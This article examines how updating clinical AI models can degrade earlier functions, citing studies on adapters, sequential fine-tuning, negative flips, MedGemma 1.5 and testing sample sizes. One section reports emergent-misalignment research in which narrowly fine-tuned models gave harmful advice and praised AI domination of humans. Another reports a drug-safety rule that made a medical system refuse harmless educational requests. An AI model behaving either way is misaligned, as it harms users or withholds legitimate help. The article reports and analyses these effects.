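| After full fine-tuning | 94.11% | 26.67% | 32.53% |
| After adding the best adapter | 89.84% | 99.05% | 90.93% |

Guessing randomly among four classes would score about 25%, so full fine-tuning left the network almost useless on kidney CT. The adapter did not change performance on either older modality, but it was 4.27 percentage points less accurate than full fine-tuning on chest X-rays.

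The adapter leaves results on the older modalities unchanged because the original parameters stay frozen and the software uses the new ones only for X-rays. A CT slice therefore goes through the same calculation as before. Performance on X-rays depends heavily on what the adapter changes. Training only a new output layer gave 70.40%, because the frozen network had never learned to extract the features X-rays require. Adapters inside the image-processing layers made up most of the difference.

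Training on CT and MRI also helped with X-rays. In one version of their method, Prangon and colleagues reused part of an adapter trained on CT and MRI, and trained only 14,340 new parameters for X-rays. Accuracy was 87.29%, compared with 81.18% when they replaced the reused part with random numbers.

The collapse after full fine-tuning is probably close to a worst case. The network had only 1.84 million parameters, the fine-tuning used no CT or MRI images, and the learning rate was as high as in the original training. A careful developer would include some CT and MRI images and use a lower learning rate. The study did not test whether retraining the old output layers would recover some of the lost accuracy. It might, if the network still extracted useful features from CT and MRI images.

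Even with an adapter, a product can behave differently on its older modalities, because its software has to recognise which kind of image it has received. The study's best detector flagged every chest X-ray as unfamiliar, but at the same threshold it also flagged 5% of images from the older modalities, CT and MRI. The detector separated the groups almost perfectly, so a threshold that flags fewer images could probably avoid most of these errors, but a team would have to check.

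### Updates that build on each other

An adapter protects old functions only if the software switches it off when they run. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) left one adapter on for everything. They used Janus-Pro-7B, a general-purpose model that uses the same central network to answer questions about images and to generate images.

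A single fine-tuning run caused no clear loss on four standard tests of untrained abilities. Separate adapters were trained on poetry, Welsh, medical abstracts, anime images and line sketches, all chosen because the model handled them poorly and training would have to change something. The result held even for the Welsh training, which had a large effect on the model's Welsh.

They then trained the same adapter three times in a row. The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

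| Training so far | Welsh | Medical text | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Welsh, anime | 4,634 | 140 | 230 |
| Welsh, anime, medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Medicine, anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 |
| Medicine, anime, Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 |

Anime training barely affected general English when it started from the original model (13.71 before, 13.78 after). When it followed the Welsh training, it left the model able to continue English sentences only with blank space, though the model still generated images in the new style.

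Standard tests did not detect this collapse. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 47.7% before the anime run and 47.2% after it. Accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, rose from 87.0% to 87.3%. Both tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, so a model that cannot write a word can still score well. When medicine came first, scores on both tests fell, including a drop from 86.8% to 81.9% on POPE.

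The third run restored the model's performance in general English, so a team that tested only the final model on general benchmarks would have found nothing wrong, even though in the first sequence the model had lost everything it learned from the Welsh training. In the other order, the model kept part of what it had learned about medical text.

The damage must have depended more on the direction of the update than on its total size. Near the bottom of a task's loss curve, moving the parameters by a distance *d* raises the loss by about ½*hd*², where *h* measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Two equal steps in the same direction therefore raise the loss four times as much as one. But in the Welsh-first sequence, the adapter's total change to the weights grew from 2.76% after the second run, when English performance had collapsed, to 3.33% after the third, when it had recovered.

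Colasurdo and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. When they trained the model on images, they penalised changes to its image outputs but not to its text outputs. When they repeated the anime run with a penalty on changes to the text outputs too, perplexity on general English ended at 13.5 instead of 230, and the model learned the anime style about as well as before. Perplexity on Welsh still rose to 169, because the penalty pulled the model towards the original version, which performed poorly on Welsh. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage but still left Welsh perplexity at 669.

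The study covers one model, and most of its training runs were not repeated. Because an image run always came between two text runs, it is unclear whether any second update would have had this effect or only one in a different modality. A clinical model trained on pathology slides for one release and report writing for the next would go through a similar sequence, so testing each type of update once, starting from the original model, would not be enough.

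### A new base model under an existing product

Many companies build products on a base model that another company trains and replaces. They tuned their prompts, search tools and safety checks to the old model, so these may work less well with the new one.

TietAI's MDIA, a system that answers clinicians' questions, is an example. It passes each question through a series of language-model agents. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which a language model grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. They replaced the model that does the clinical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the score fell. In the next version, they also gave the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message, and the score rose:

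| Reasoning model | Last message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.522 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.506 | 0.585 |

The fall of 0.016 is smaller than the stated error of about 0.022 on each score, so it could be chance. A second grading model found a fall of the same size, but it graded the same answers, so its result does not rule out chance. The newer model may have scored lower because it wrote shorter answers (35% shorter in cardiology) and left out facts that earn points under the criteria.

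Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the newer model is better overall because it handles follow-up questions better. The table lacks the result that would test this, which is the old model's score with the whole-conversation format. They credit that format with a gain of 6.3 points, but they measure the gain from the old model's score of 0.522, so it includes the effect of changing models. With the newer model in both versions, the gain was 7.9 points. If the old model had gained as much from the format, it would still be slightly ahead of the newer one.

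A product can change in unexpected places even when its models stay the same. Cruz and Rey-Blanco added a rule that made the system use a two-part template when a request contained little information. The score rose by 3.4 points in a trial on 50 questions but fell by about 2.5 on all 525. It rose by 22.3 points on the 17 surgery questions and fell by 22.0 on the eight rheumatology questions, though with so few questions, much of either change could be chance. When they extended a drug-safety check from writing tasks to every request in another trial, the score on 50 questions fell by 13.8 points because the system began to refuse harmless educational requests that mentioned a drug.

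*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports a larger experiment outside medicine that kept each prompt fixed and varied only the base model. Successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones on two datasets. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. With a different prompt, which broke the decision into a list of questions, the same replacement raised accuracy on both. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a supplier's own test results to predict how a new base model will work with the prompts in its product.

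### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that were not in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then sometimes answered unrelated questions with harmful advice or praise for the domination of humans by AI.

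*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Some of these models gave harmful or hostile answers to up to 40% of a small set of open-ended, non-medical questions. A very small adapter was enough to cause this, and because it stayed active for every question, freezing the original parameters offered no protection.

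These experiments used deliberately incorrect training data, and another language model judged most of the answers. An ordinary clinical dataset with some mistaken labels would influence a model much less strongly in the same direction, and may have no such effect. The change may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes a medical model and tests it only on medical questions would not notice changes in its behaviour elsewhere.

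### Right answers that become wrong

An update can also harm patients within a function whose average score improves. Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 chest X-rays:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 820 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 100 |

An update can raise accuracy from 85% to 87% on 1,000 patients and still cause 30 negative flips, which are cases where the old model was right and the updated one is wrong. The net gain is the 50 old errors that the update fixes minus the 30 negative flips, which is 20 patients, or 2 percentage points.

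The two accuracies alone are not enough to work out how many answers flipped from right to wrong. With 85% and 87% on 1,000 patients, the number could be anywhere from 0, if the new version kept every correct answer and fixed 20 errors, to 130, if the old version had been right about every patient the new one got wrong. To count the flips, the team has to keep both versions' answers for each patient.

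Researchers also use different denominators for the negative flip rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines it as a share of the cases that the old version got right. In the example, that is 30 out of 850, or 3.5%, compared with 3.0% as a share of all cases.

The choice of denominator matters for the search experiments. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o mini got right. But accuracy fell by 20 to 22 percentage points from a starting level below 61%, and losing 28% of the correct judgements could lower it by at most 17 points. The numbers fit if 28.0% is a share of all judgements, in which case the new model got wrong almost half of what the old one got right. On the same reading, 5.7% of all judgements went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.5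 Flash Lite, or about a tenth of the previously correct ones, while accuracy rose on both datasets. In the smaller step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% went from right to wrong.

Some flips may be unrelated to the update, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Yu and colleagues ran Gemini Flash three times on one dataset and found almost identical averages, but individual answers could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Running the old version twice and counting the answers that flip between runs would give a baseline for flips that occur without an update.

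If software could predict which answers were likely to flip after an update, it could send those cases to a doctor or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested possible predictors on six updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. The predictors were the models' confidence and several measures of how much the old and new versions differed on a question.

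No signal worked best everywhere. The new version's confidence was the strongest predictor on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, adding a measure of how much more probability the new version assigned to its answer than the old version assigned to that same answer often helped. Combining several measures of difference rarely beat the best single one. The old version's low confidence predicted the flips fairly well on one multiple-choice test, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84 for updates within a model family, but hardly better than chance on one of the programming tests, so the flips were not simply cases that were hard for the old version.

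Errors introduced by an update are also harder to predict in use than in a study. On the multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence predicted them with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version had answered correctly, but a hospital wouldn't know which questions those were. Across all questions, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the new version also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

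Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net benefit. The gain was 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems, and they had picked the signal after seeing the results. None of the study's six tests was specifically medical or used images, and most of its signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies selling model access often do not provide.

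### What clinicians have learned about the old version

New errors can do more harm than old ones because doctors learn where a tool tends to fail. Suppose a radiologist knows that the old version is unreliable on portable X-rays, so she reads all of those herself and accepts its other results. In this invented example, she catches every error on portable X-rays and none of the others:

| Per 1,000 patients | Old version | New version |
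|---|---|---|
| Errors on portable X-rays, which she catches | 80 | 30 |
| Errors on other X-rays, which she misses | 20 | 50 |
| All errors by the software | 100 | 80 |

The software makes a fifth fewer errors, but the number that reach patients rises from 20 to 50. She would have to find out about the new pattern of errors before she could adjust to it.

The idea comes from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). In its experiments, people recruited online repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and so learned when it was wrong. An update that made the system more accurate could still lower the combined performance of person and system if it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it. The paper proposes a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. This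 equals one minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu define it.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained ordinary classifiers on more data, including one that predicted death in hospital, and found that the updates were often incompatible with the earlier versions. Penalising new errors during training improved compatibility, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. Their participants were not clinicians, and the task was much simpler than reading a scan. Incompatible updates would affect a radiologist less if they already check every result, but might affect them more if they rely on the software to decide which scans to read first.

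### From MedGemma 1 to MedGemma 1.5

Google's update of its 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model is a rare public example of what happened to a clinical foundation model's old functions when it gained new ones. MedGemma 1.5 added the ability to interpret CT and MRI volumes and whole pathology slides and to locate anatomical structures, and it reads laboratory reports better. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* includes both versions' scores on 18 of the original medical tests and one general test. The scores are all percentages, but not all of them measure accuracy.

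| Test | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about health records (EHRQA) | 67.6 | 89.6 | +22.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease (EyePACS) | 64.9 | 76.8 | +11.9 |
| Expert questions, text and images (MedXpertQA) | 18.8 | 26.4 | +7.6 |
| Writing chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | 21.9 | 27.2 | +5.3 |
| US medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64.4 | 69.1 | +4.7 |
| Indian medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 55.7 | 59.8 | +4.1 |
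| African medical questions (AfriMed-QA) | 52.0 | 56.0 | +4.0 |
| Expert questions, text only (MedXpertQA) | 14.2 | 16.4 | +2.2 |
| Skin conditions (DermMCQA) | 71.8 | 73.5 | +1.7 |
| Chest X-rays, original labels (MIMIC-CXR) | 40.5 | 41.5 | +1.0 |
| Chest X-rays, labels checked by radiologists (MIMIC-CXR) | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 |
| Pathology images (PathMCQA) | 69.8 | 70.0 | +0.2 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 48.1 | 48.2 | +0.1 |
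| Medical subjects (MMLU) | 70.0 | 69.7 | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 50.1 | 48.4 | −1.7 |
| Questions about scans (VQA-RAD) | 49.9 | 48.1 | −1.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 39.1 | 33.8 | −5.3 |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 73.4 | 67.6 | −5.8 |
| Questions about scans (SLAKE) | 72.3 | 59.8 | −12.5 |

Thirteen of the medical scores rose and five fell, as did the general score. Some of the rises mean little. The gain on AfriMed-QA is one extra correct answer out of 25, and on pathology images it is one out of 450. The largest gain, on health records, came after Google added that dataset's training questions, which the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 was not trained on. For diabetic eye disease, the two technical reports give different test sizes, 3,161 and 3,614 images, so the scores may not come from the same patients.

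Google calls the losses on SLAKE and VQA-RAD minor and notes that these tests score an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses points. That could explain much of the 12.5-point fall on SLAKE, especially as Google had also changed the prompt. The scoring method cannot explain the fall on PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe. The net loss there was 29 of 500 questions, more than chance would usually produce. On MMLU Pro the net loss was about 640 of 12,032 questions, which Google attributes to specialising a small model for medical imaging and considers a worthwhile trade.

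Google froze the image encoder for this update, so the lower scores on image tests must come from changes to the language decoder, which serves every function, or from how Google ran the tests. Google changed the prompts and, on the medical text tests, also told the model to think before answering if necessary. Most of the MedGemma 1 scores come from the original *MedGemma Technical Report*. Running both versions with both sets of prompts would separate the effect of the decoder changes from that of the prompts, as it would have for MDIA.

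Google did not repeat every original test. For MedGemma 1, it measured accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in SLAKE and VQA-RAD separately. The new report omits these figures for MedGemma 1.5, which would show whether scores fell only because of wording. It also combines the MMLU medical subjects into one score, whereas the first report listed seven, from anatomy to virology.

Two other general tests, one of knowledge in several languages and one of questions with images, are missing altogether. For MedGemma 1, a radiologist compared 306 of the model's chest X-ray reports with the originals and judged that 81% would lead to the same clinical decision or a better one, but this review is missing too. The higher automated score for report writing can't replace it, because the score doesn't distinguish harmless omissions from dangerous ones.

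The new report has no results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital, and it does not count negative flips, which are questions the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. On MedQA, the number of correct answers rose from about 820 to about 880 out of 1,273, which means there could be anywhere from zero to 393 negative flips. Because the weights of both versions are public, anyone who wants to replace MedGemma 1 in a product can run both on the same questions and count the negative flips.

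## Which model designs limit the damage?

An update can change an old function only through something the old and new functions share. Developers can therefore leave the old path through the network unchanged, send different inputs through different parameters, keep training on old cases, or give each task its own model. Most of these designs reduce forgetting but do not rule it out. Only an unchanged path guarantees identical answers, and several common engineering choices break that guarantee. Gradient-balancing methods help little because they can only balance tasks still in the training data.

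### Freezing the trunk and adding adapters

The most widely used adapter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

and training changes only *A* and *B*. If the software leaves out *BAx* for the old functions, they still compute *Wx* with the same *W*, so the output is identical for every patient. Prangon and colleagues confirmed this by measurement, at some cost in accuracy on the new modality.

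Freezing the network can reduce accuracy more when it lacks the right features. *MedSeqFT* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took a network pretrained only on CT, adapted it to outline organs and tumours, and scored it by the Dice coefficient, which is 100 when the outlines overlap perfectly. On five CT tasks, the best LoRA adapter averaged 64.1, against 65.3 for full fine-tuning. On five MRI tasks, it averaged 64.7, against 73.2 for full fine-tuning.

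The guarantee fails if anything on the old path changes:

- **Merged adapters.** Some developers add *BA* into *W* after training, so that every input goes through the sum. The old path then exists only if they have kept a copy of *W*.
- **Shared preprocessing.** If engineers change how the software prepares a scan, *x* changes, and so does *Wx*. Moving the brightness range in MedGemma's blue channel would do this to every CT function.
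- **Shared routing.** Some models have a router, a small network that chooses which adapters process an input. Retraining it can send an old input to different adapters. *Wx* stays the same, but the answer may not. This drift is stronger in deeper layers, according to *SAME* (2026), and *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) notes that most methods that keep adding adapters do little about it.
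- **A replaced trunk.** A new base model changes *W* itself, so every function needs testing again.

Old adapters may also work badly on a new base model. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then trained the base further in stages on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news. After each stage, the old adapter scored lower than it had on the original base, though still higher than using no adapter. In their example, retraining an adapter takes about four hours on one processor, so a company with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 processor-hours. Sometimes an old adapter can't be reused at all. In an upgrade described in *Heirloom* (2026), the old adapter had nowhere to attach because the new base had fewer layers, most of a different type.

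Freezing old adapters isn't enough to protect performance on earlier tasks if the software runs all the adapters together. *An Empirical Analysis of Continual Learning for Heterogeneous Medical Visual Question Answering* (Shaaban, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested O-LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model. O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones and pushes the new one to be orthogonal to them, so that it responds to different directions in the input. The model wasn't given each question's task, so it added up all the adapters' outputs. After five tasks, the model had lost all of its earlier performance on image classification.

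Making a new adapter orthogonal to the old one does not keep old answers from changing. Suppose the old adapter reads only the first number of an input and the new adapter reads only the second. The two are orthogonal, but the new adapter still changes the output for any old input whose second number isn't zero.

Training fewer parameters is also not enough to show that a model forgets less, according to a review of 705 studies by Phuntsho and colleagues. Only 68 of those studies reported the number of trained parameters.

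### Routing inputs to different experts

Freezing the base model does not protect what an adapter has learned. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a general vision-language model on questions about the eye and then about pathology images. With a standard adapter, the model lost over 50% of its accuracy on the eye questions.

The standard adapter failed because both rounds of training changed the same *A* and *B*. Everything the model had learned from the eye data was in *BA*, not in the frozen *W*. The pathology training included no eye questions, so it could overwrite *BA*. The adapter's small size may make the overwriting worse. In *PASs-MoE*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a single adapter forces every task's changes into the same few directions. When they trained a single adapter on seven tasks in sequence, its accuracy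 on mathematics questions fell from 54% to zero.

A mixture of adapters, called experts, spreads the changes out. The layer computes

*Wx* + Σ *Rᵢ*(*x*) *BᵢAᵢx*

where the router gives expert *i* the weight *Rᵢ*(*x*). If the router selects two of eight experts, a training example changes only those two. In the eye-then-pathology test, an ordinary mixture of this kind lost over 20% of its earlier accuracy.

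MedQwen, proposed by Nejati Manzari and colleagues, lost 5%. It differs from the ordinary mixture mainly in how the experts start. MedQwen splits each pretrained matrix *W* into a sum of simpler matrices, ordered by size, and starts each expert from a different part of this sum, whereas ordinary experts start from zero. It subtracts the experts' average starting contribution from *W* so that the model initially behaves much as before, then trains the experts and the router with a larger scaling factor than usual. One pass through the training data took 29 hours and 19 minutes, four minutes longer than with the ordinary mixture, and used the same amount of memory.

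MedQwen offers no guarantee, and it is unclear why it forgets less. Across nine datasets, each of its eight experts handled about an eighth of the work, partly because the training penalised uneven loads. Nejati Manzari and colleagues take the even load as a sign that the experts stay distinct. But if every dataset uses all eight about equally, pathology training must also change experts that the eye questions rely on. The test also tracked only the eye questions, so MedQwen could have forgotten little because it learned little about pathology.

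Blending all the experts can protect earlier tasks better than selecting a few. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.1 points with one adapter, 15.3 when the router selected a few experts and 6.6 when it blended all of them. Their method reduced the drop to 2.2 points. It removes the separate router, weights each expert by how strongly its *A* matrix responds to the input, and penalises changes to the directions that earlier tasks used most.

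### Adding features learned from the new task

Residual feature integration addresses negative transfer on the new task rather than forgetting of old ones. In *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) freeze the pretrained network and use its features, *f*(*x*). They also train a smaller network, *h*(*x*), on the new task's raw data, and a final layer combines *f*(*x*) and *h*(*x*). If the pretrained features are good, *h* only has to learn what they miss, and the final layer can use *h*(*x*) alone if they are useless.

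The paper proves a limit on the expected error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. With *n* training examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

*n*^(−2β/(2β+*d*)) + *p*/*n*

Here *d* is the number of input values, β measures how smooth the true relationship is, and *p* is the number of pretrained features. The first term is the best rate that training from scratch can achieve in general, and it shrinks further if the pretrained features are informative. The second term is the error added by fitting a weight to each feature. With β = 1.5 and *d* = 3, the first term halves when *n* quadruples.

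The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent and come from the same population as future patients.
- The true relationship is smooth, and so is the part that the pretrained features miss.
- The noise follows a bell curve.
- Training minimises squared error and finds the best possible solution.
- Developers choose the size of *h* to suit the amount of data.

"Sufficient to prevent" is therefore a strong phrase for a guarantee about rates, because on a real dataset the combined model's error could still be larger, by some constant factor, than that of a model trained from scratch. The limit is also of little use for images, since with 10,000 pixels and β = 1.5, a million examples reduce the first term by only 0.4%.

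The paper reports that the method consistently protected performance on image, text and tabular benchmarks, including ones with mislabelled data. The method can also add a modality after pretraining. In one experiment, the second network supplied spatial information to a single-cell model pretrained without any. Each task requires training and running an extra network. As with adapters, old functions are preserved as long as the path that computes them is unchanged.

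### Rehearsing old cases

Replay keeps some old training cases and mixes them with the new ones, so that the loss rises again when old performance falls. Shaaban and colleagues compared it with two methods that do not store old cases. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each parameter mattered to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Distillation penalises the new model for departing from the previous version's outputs. All of them trained one adapter on the frozen MedGemma model. The table shows how much of its best performance each version had lost by the end:

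| Method | Classification | Classification with several labels | Detection | Cell counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay, up to 100 cases per task | 50% | 35% | 100% | 21% |
| EWC | 40% | 47% | 24% | 0% |
| Distillation | 30% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The version with distillation showed no forgetting on detection only because it scored 0.00 on that task throughout. Detection was weak in every version, including one trained on all the tasks together.

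The order of training also mattered. Report writing came last in this sequence. When it came earlier, most versions went on to give long answers to questions that needed short ones, and their scores fell. So some of the measured forgetting is a change in answer format, which a hospital's software might be able to correct.

On medical image questions in the seven-task comparison by Hou and colleagues, replay lost 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 for their own method, and ended with the highest accuracy of all the methods, at 31.8%.

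Replay requires developers to keep patients' data, and a small store will miss rare cases. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 100 patients has only about a 10% chance of including anyone with it. Replay adds no protection for cases that never enter the store.

After each task, MedSeqFT keeps the scans most like the original pretraining data, judged by how well the original model handles them. During the next task, it penalises the image encoder for changing its output on those scans. It then compresses what the encoder has learned into a small adapter and merges this into the previous encoder. Its average Dice score on the five CT tasks was 68.3, compared with 66.1 for plain sequential training. In a simpler version of the method, storing selected scans gave a score of 67.1, but storing random ones gave 65.8, which is worse than plain sequential training.

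These scores show that earlier tasks helped later ones, but not that the model remembered the earlier ones. Ye and colleagues tested the liver task, which came first, before the other training began and did not retest it at the end, so its score is 76.5 in every sequential version. Training took 27.0 hours instead of 21.1.

### Protecting selected modules

A developer can also freeze only the parts of a network that matter most to its old functions. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, did this with Alcmaeon, a model trained on more than 425,000 brain MRI volumes and maps derived from them. After pretraining, they trained it in turn, without replay, on scans from healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric studies, and brain tumours. After each stage, they ranked the modules by their activity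 and effect on the loss, then froze the highest-ranked ones.

They tested how accurately the model could reconstruct scans, in decibels. A loss of 10 decibels means that the squared error has grown tenfold.

| Method | Forgetting, brain only | Forgetting, whole image | Accuracy on tumour scans, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.93 | 4.83 | 24.45 |
| EWC | 10.20 | 3.22 | 19.26 |
| Protected modules | 0.03 | 2.04 | 22.75 |

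EWC was one of the better methods for MedGemma, but here a model trained with it forgot more than an unprotected model when the test covered only the brain. The EWC model seemed more stable on whole images, but it had also learned the tumour scans poorly. A method that works for one model may not work for another.

The protected version learned the tumour scans less well than the unprotected one. Its structural similarity score was also lower, at 0.688 against 0.802 when the model took two images at a time. By the end, the method had frozen 50 of the 120 modules in the image generator. At that pace, none would be left to train after about six more domains.

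Nor does freezing a module fix its output. Trainable modules earlier in the network can still change what it receives.

Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better clinical predictions. Protected modules and EWC both scored 0.601, where 0.5 is chance, at ranking 1,551 adults with glioma by risk of death. Protected modules were clearly better at predicting outcomes after brain surgery, with 75% accuracy against 59% without protection and 44% for EWC, but that test had only 49 patients.

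### Separate specialist models

If each task has its own model, the tasks can't be coupled through shared weights. Updating a liver model, for example, can't change a lung model, although both may still depend on the same preprocessing or labels.

The usual objection is that specialists cannot learn from each other's data. The CT experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a shared starting point recovers most of the benefit:

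| Training | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Separate models, from scratch | 57.6 |
| Separate models, from one pretrained network | 65.3 |
| One model fine-tuned on all five tasks (UniSeg) | 66.1 |

Joint fine-tuning added only 0.8 points to the 7.7-point gain from common pretraining. It also lowered the pancreas score from 67.2 to 66.7 and slightly increased the average boundary error. With another pretrained network, joint fine-tuning added 1.6 points. Some test sets were small, with only 13 scans for the lung, so differences of this size are uncertain.

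MedSeqFT did better than either approach, and developers could use it to build a series of specialists by saving a copy of the model after each task. Each specialist would have learned from the ones before it, and later training could not harm the saved copies.

Specialists need more storage and more maintenance work. The base model in *Heirloom* has 1.7 billion parameters, so 20 full copies would take up 68 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with about 4 gigabytes for one base and 20 adapters. Repeated work is the larger problem. If a team finds a labelling error that affected all 20 models, it has to retrain and test each one. Replacing the common base requires the same work, and the hospital runs a mixture of old and new versions until it is finished.

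### Evidence on patient groups and rare conditions

An untouched path protects every patient group without a separate test, because no patient's output changes. Separate models do the same for tasks that an update leaves alone. The other designs reduce average losses, so a developer would have to check each group. None of these studies measured forgetting by age, sex or ethnicity. Nejati Manzari and colleagues report only overall accuracy on the eye questions, even though the dataset, Harvard-FairVLMed, was made for fairness research. The theorem on residual features also limits only the average error.

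There is slightly more evidence on individual conditions. Shaaban and colleagues gave rare and common classes equal weight when scoring classification, but published only one figure for the whole task. In one test, Ye and colleagues scored tumours and healthy tissue separately. Starting from the MedSeqFT model instead of the original raised the Dice score for kidney tumours from 68.5 to 72.0 and left the score for the kidney itself almost unchanged. Only the generalist-specialist study by Kaiser and colleagues compared designs class by class on conditions with few training images.

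## How much testing shows that nothing else got worse?

The possible effects of an update form a grid. Each cell is one task in one modality for one subgroup, such as finding a collapsed lung on chest X-rays of women over 80. To show that an update did no harm, a developer needs evidence from every cell that matters. The usual tool is a non-inferiority test, which assesses statistically whether any drop in performance from a reference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The margin is necessary because no finite test can show that performance is exactly unchanged.

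A realistic grid has dozens of cells, and each typically requires a few hundred patients who have the condition. If the condition is rare, finding enough patients for one cell could mean scanning more than half a million people.

### The cost of one cell

Suppose the old version detects 90% of cases, and the team wants to rule out a fall to 85%. It accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a version that has really fallen that far. It also wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of passing a version that is still at 90%. With a normal approximation, the number of positive cases is

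*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the sensitivity of 0.90, *m* is the margin of 0.05, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for 2.5% error and 80% power. The answer is about 283. A more cautious version of the formula, which allows for the greater random variation at 85%, gives 363.

If one patient in 2,000 has the condition, finding 283 positive cases takes about 566,000 unselected patients. Finding that many in a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients takes more than 11 million.

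Tighter margins require far more positive cases, because the formula divides by *m* squared. A margin of 2.5 points requires 1,131, and a margin of one point requires 7,064. The formula also assumes that the update did no harm. If sensitivity fell to 88%, which a 5-point margin allows, the team would need about 921 positive cases for the same chance of passing.

Published studies use similar settings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a margin of 5 points and an error rate of 2.5%. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* used a looser margin of 10 points and an error rate of 5%, which reduced the required sample to 112 cancers, or 373 patients at the expected prevalence of 30%.

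A study planned only to give a narrow confidence interval will be too small to test reliably for non-inferiority. In an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points requires 692 patients at 20% prevalence, or about 139 positive cases. With 139 positive cases, an update that changed nothing would pass the non-inferiority test only about half the time.

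### Running both versions on the same patients

The figure of 283 is correct only if the old version's 90% is known exactly. If the team has to measure the two versions on separate groups of patients, it needs about 566 positive cases for each version.

Running both versions on the same patients is usually much cheaper. Patients on whom both are right, or both wrong, add nothing to the difference between them. If sensitivity is unchanged, the disagreement rate among positive cases replaces *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula:

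| Positive cases on which the versions disagree | Positive cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 63 |
| 6% | 189 |
| 9% | 283 |
| 18% | 566 |

If the two versions' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of positive cases, and a paired test would need as many cases per version as an unpaired one. Specificity needs its own comparison, on patients without the condition, as *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes. The disagreement rate is unknown until both versions have run, so *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* proposes recalculating the sample size partway through the study. Passing the test doesn't rule out negative flips, because a 6% disagreement rate could consist of 3% new errors and 3% corrected ones.

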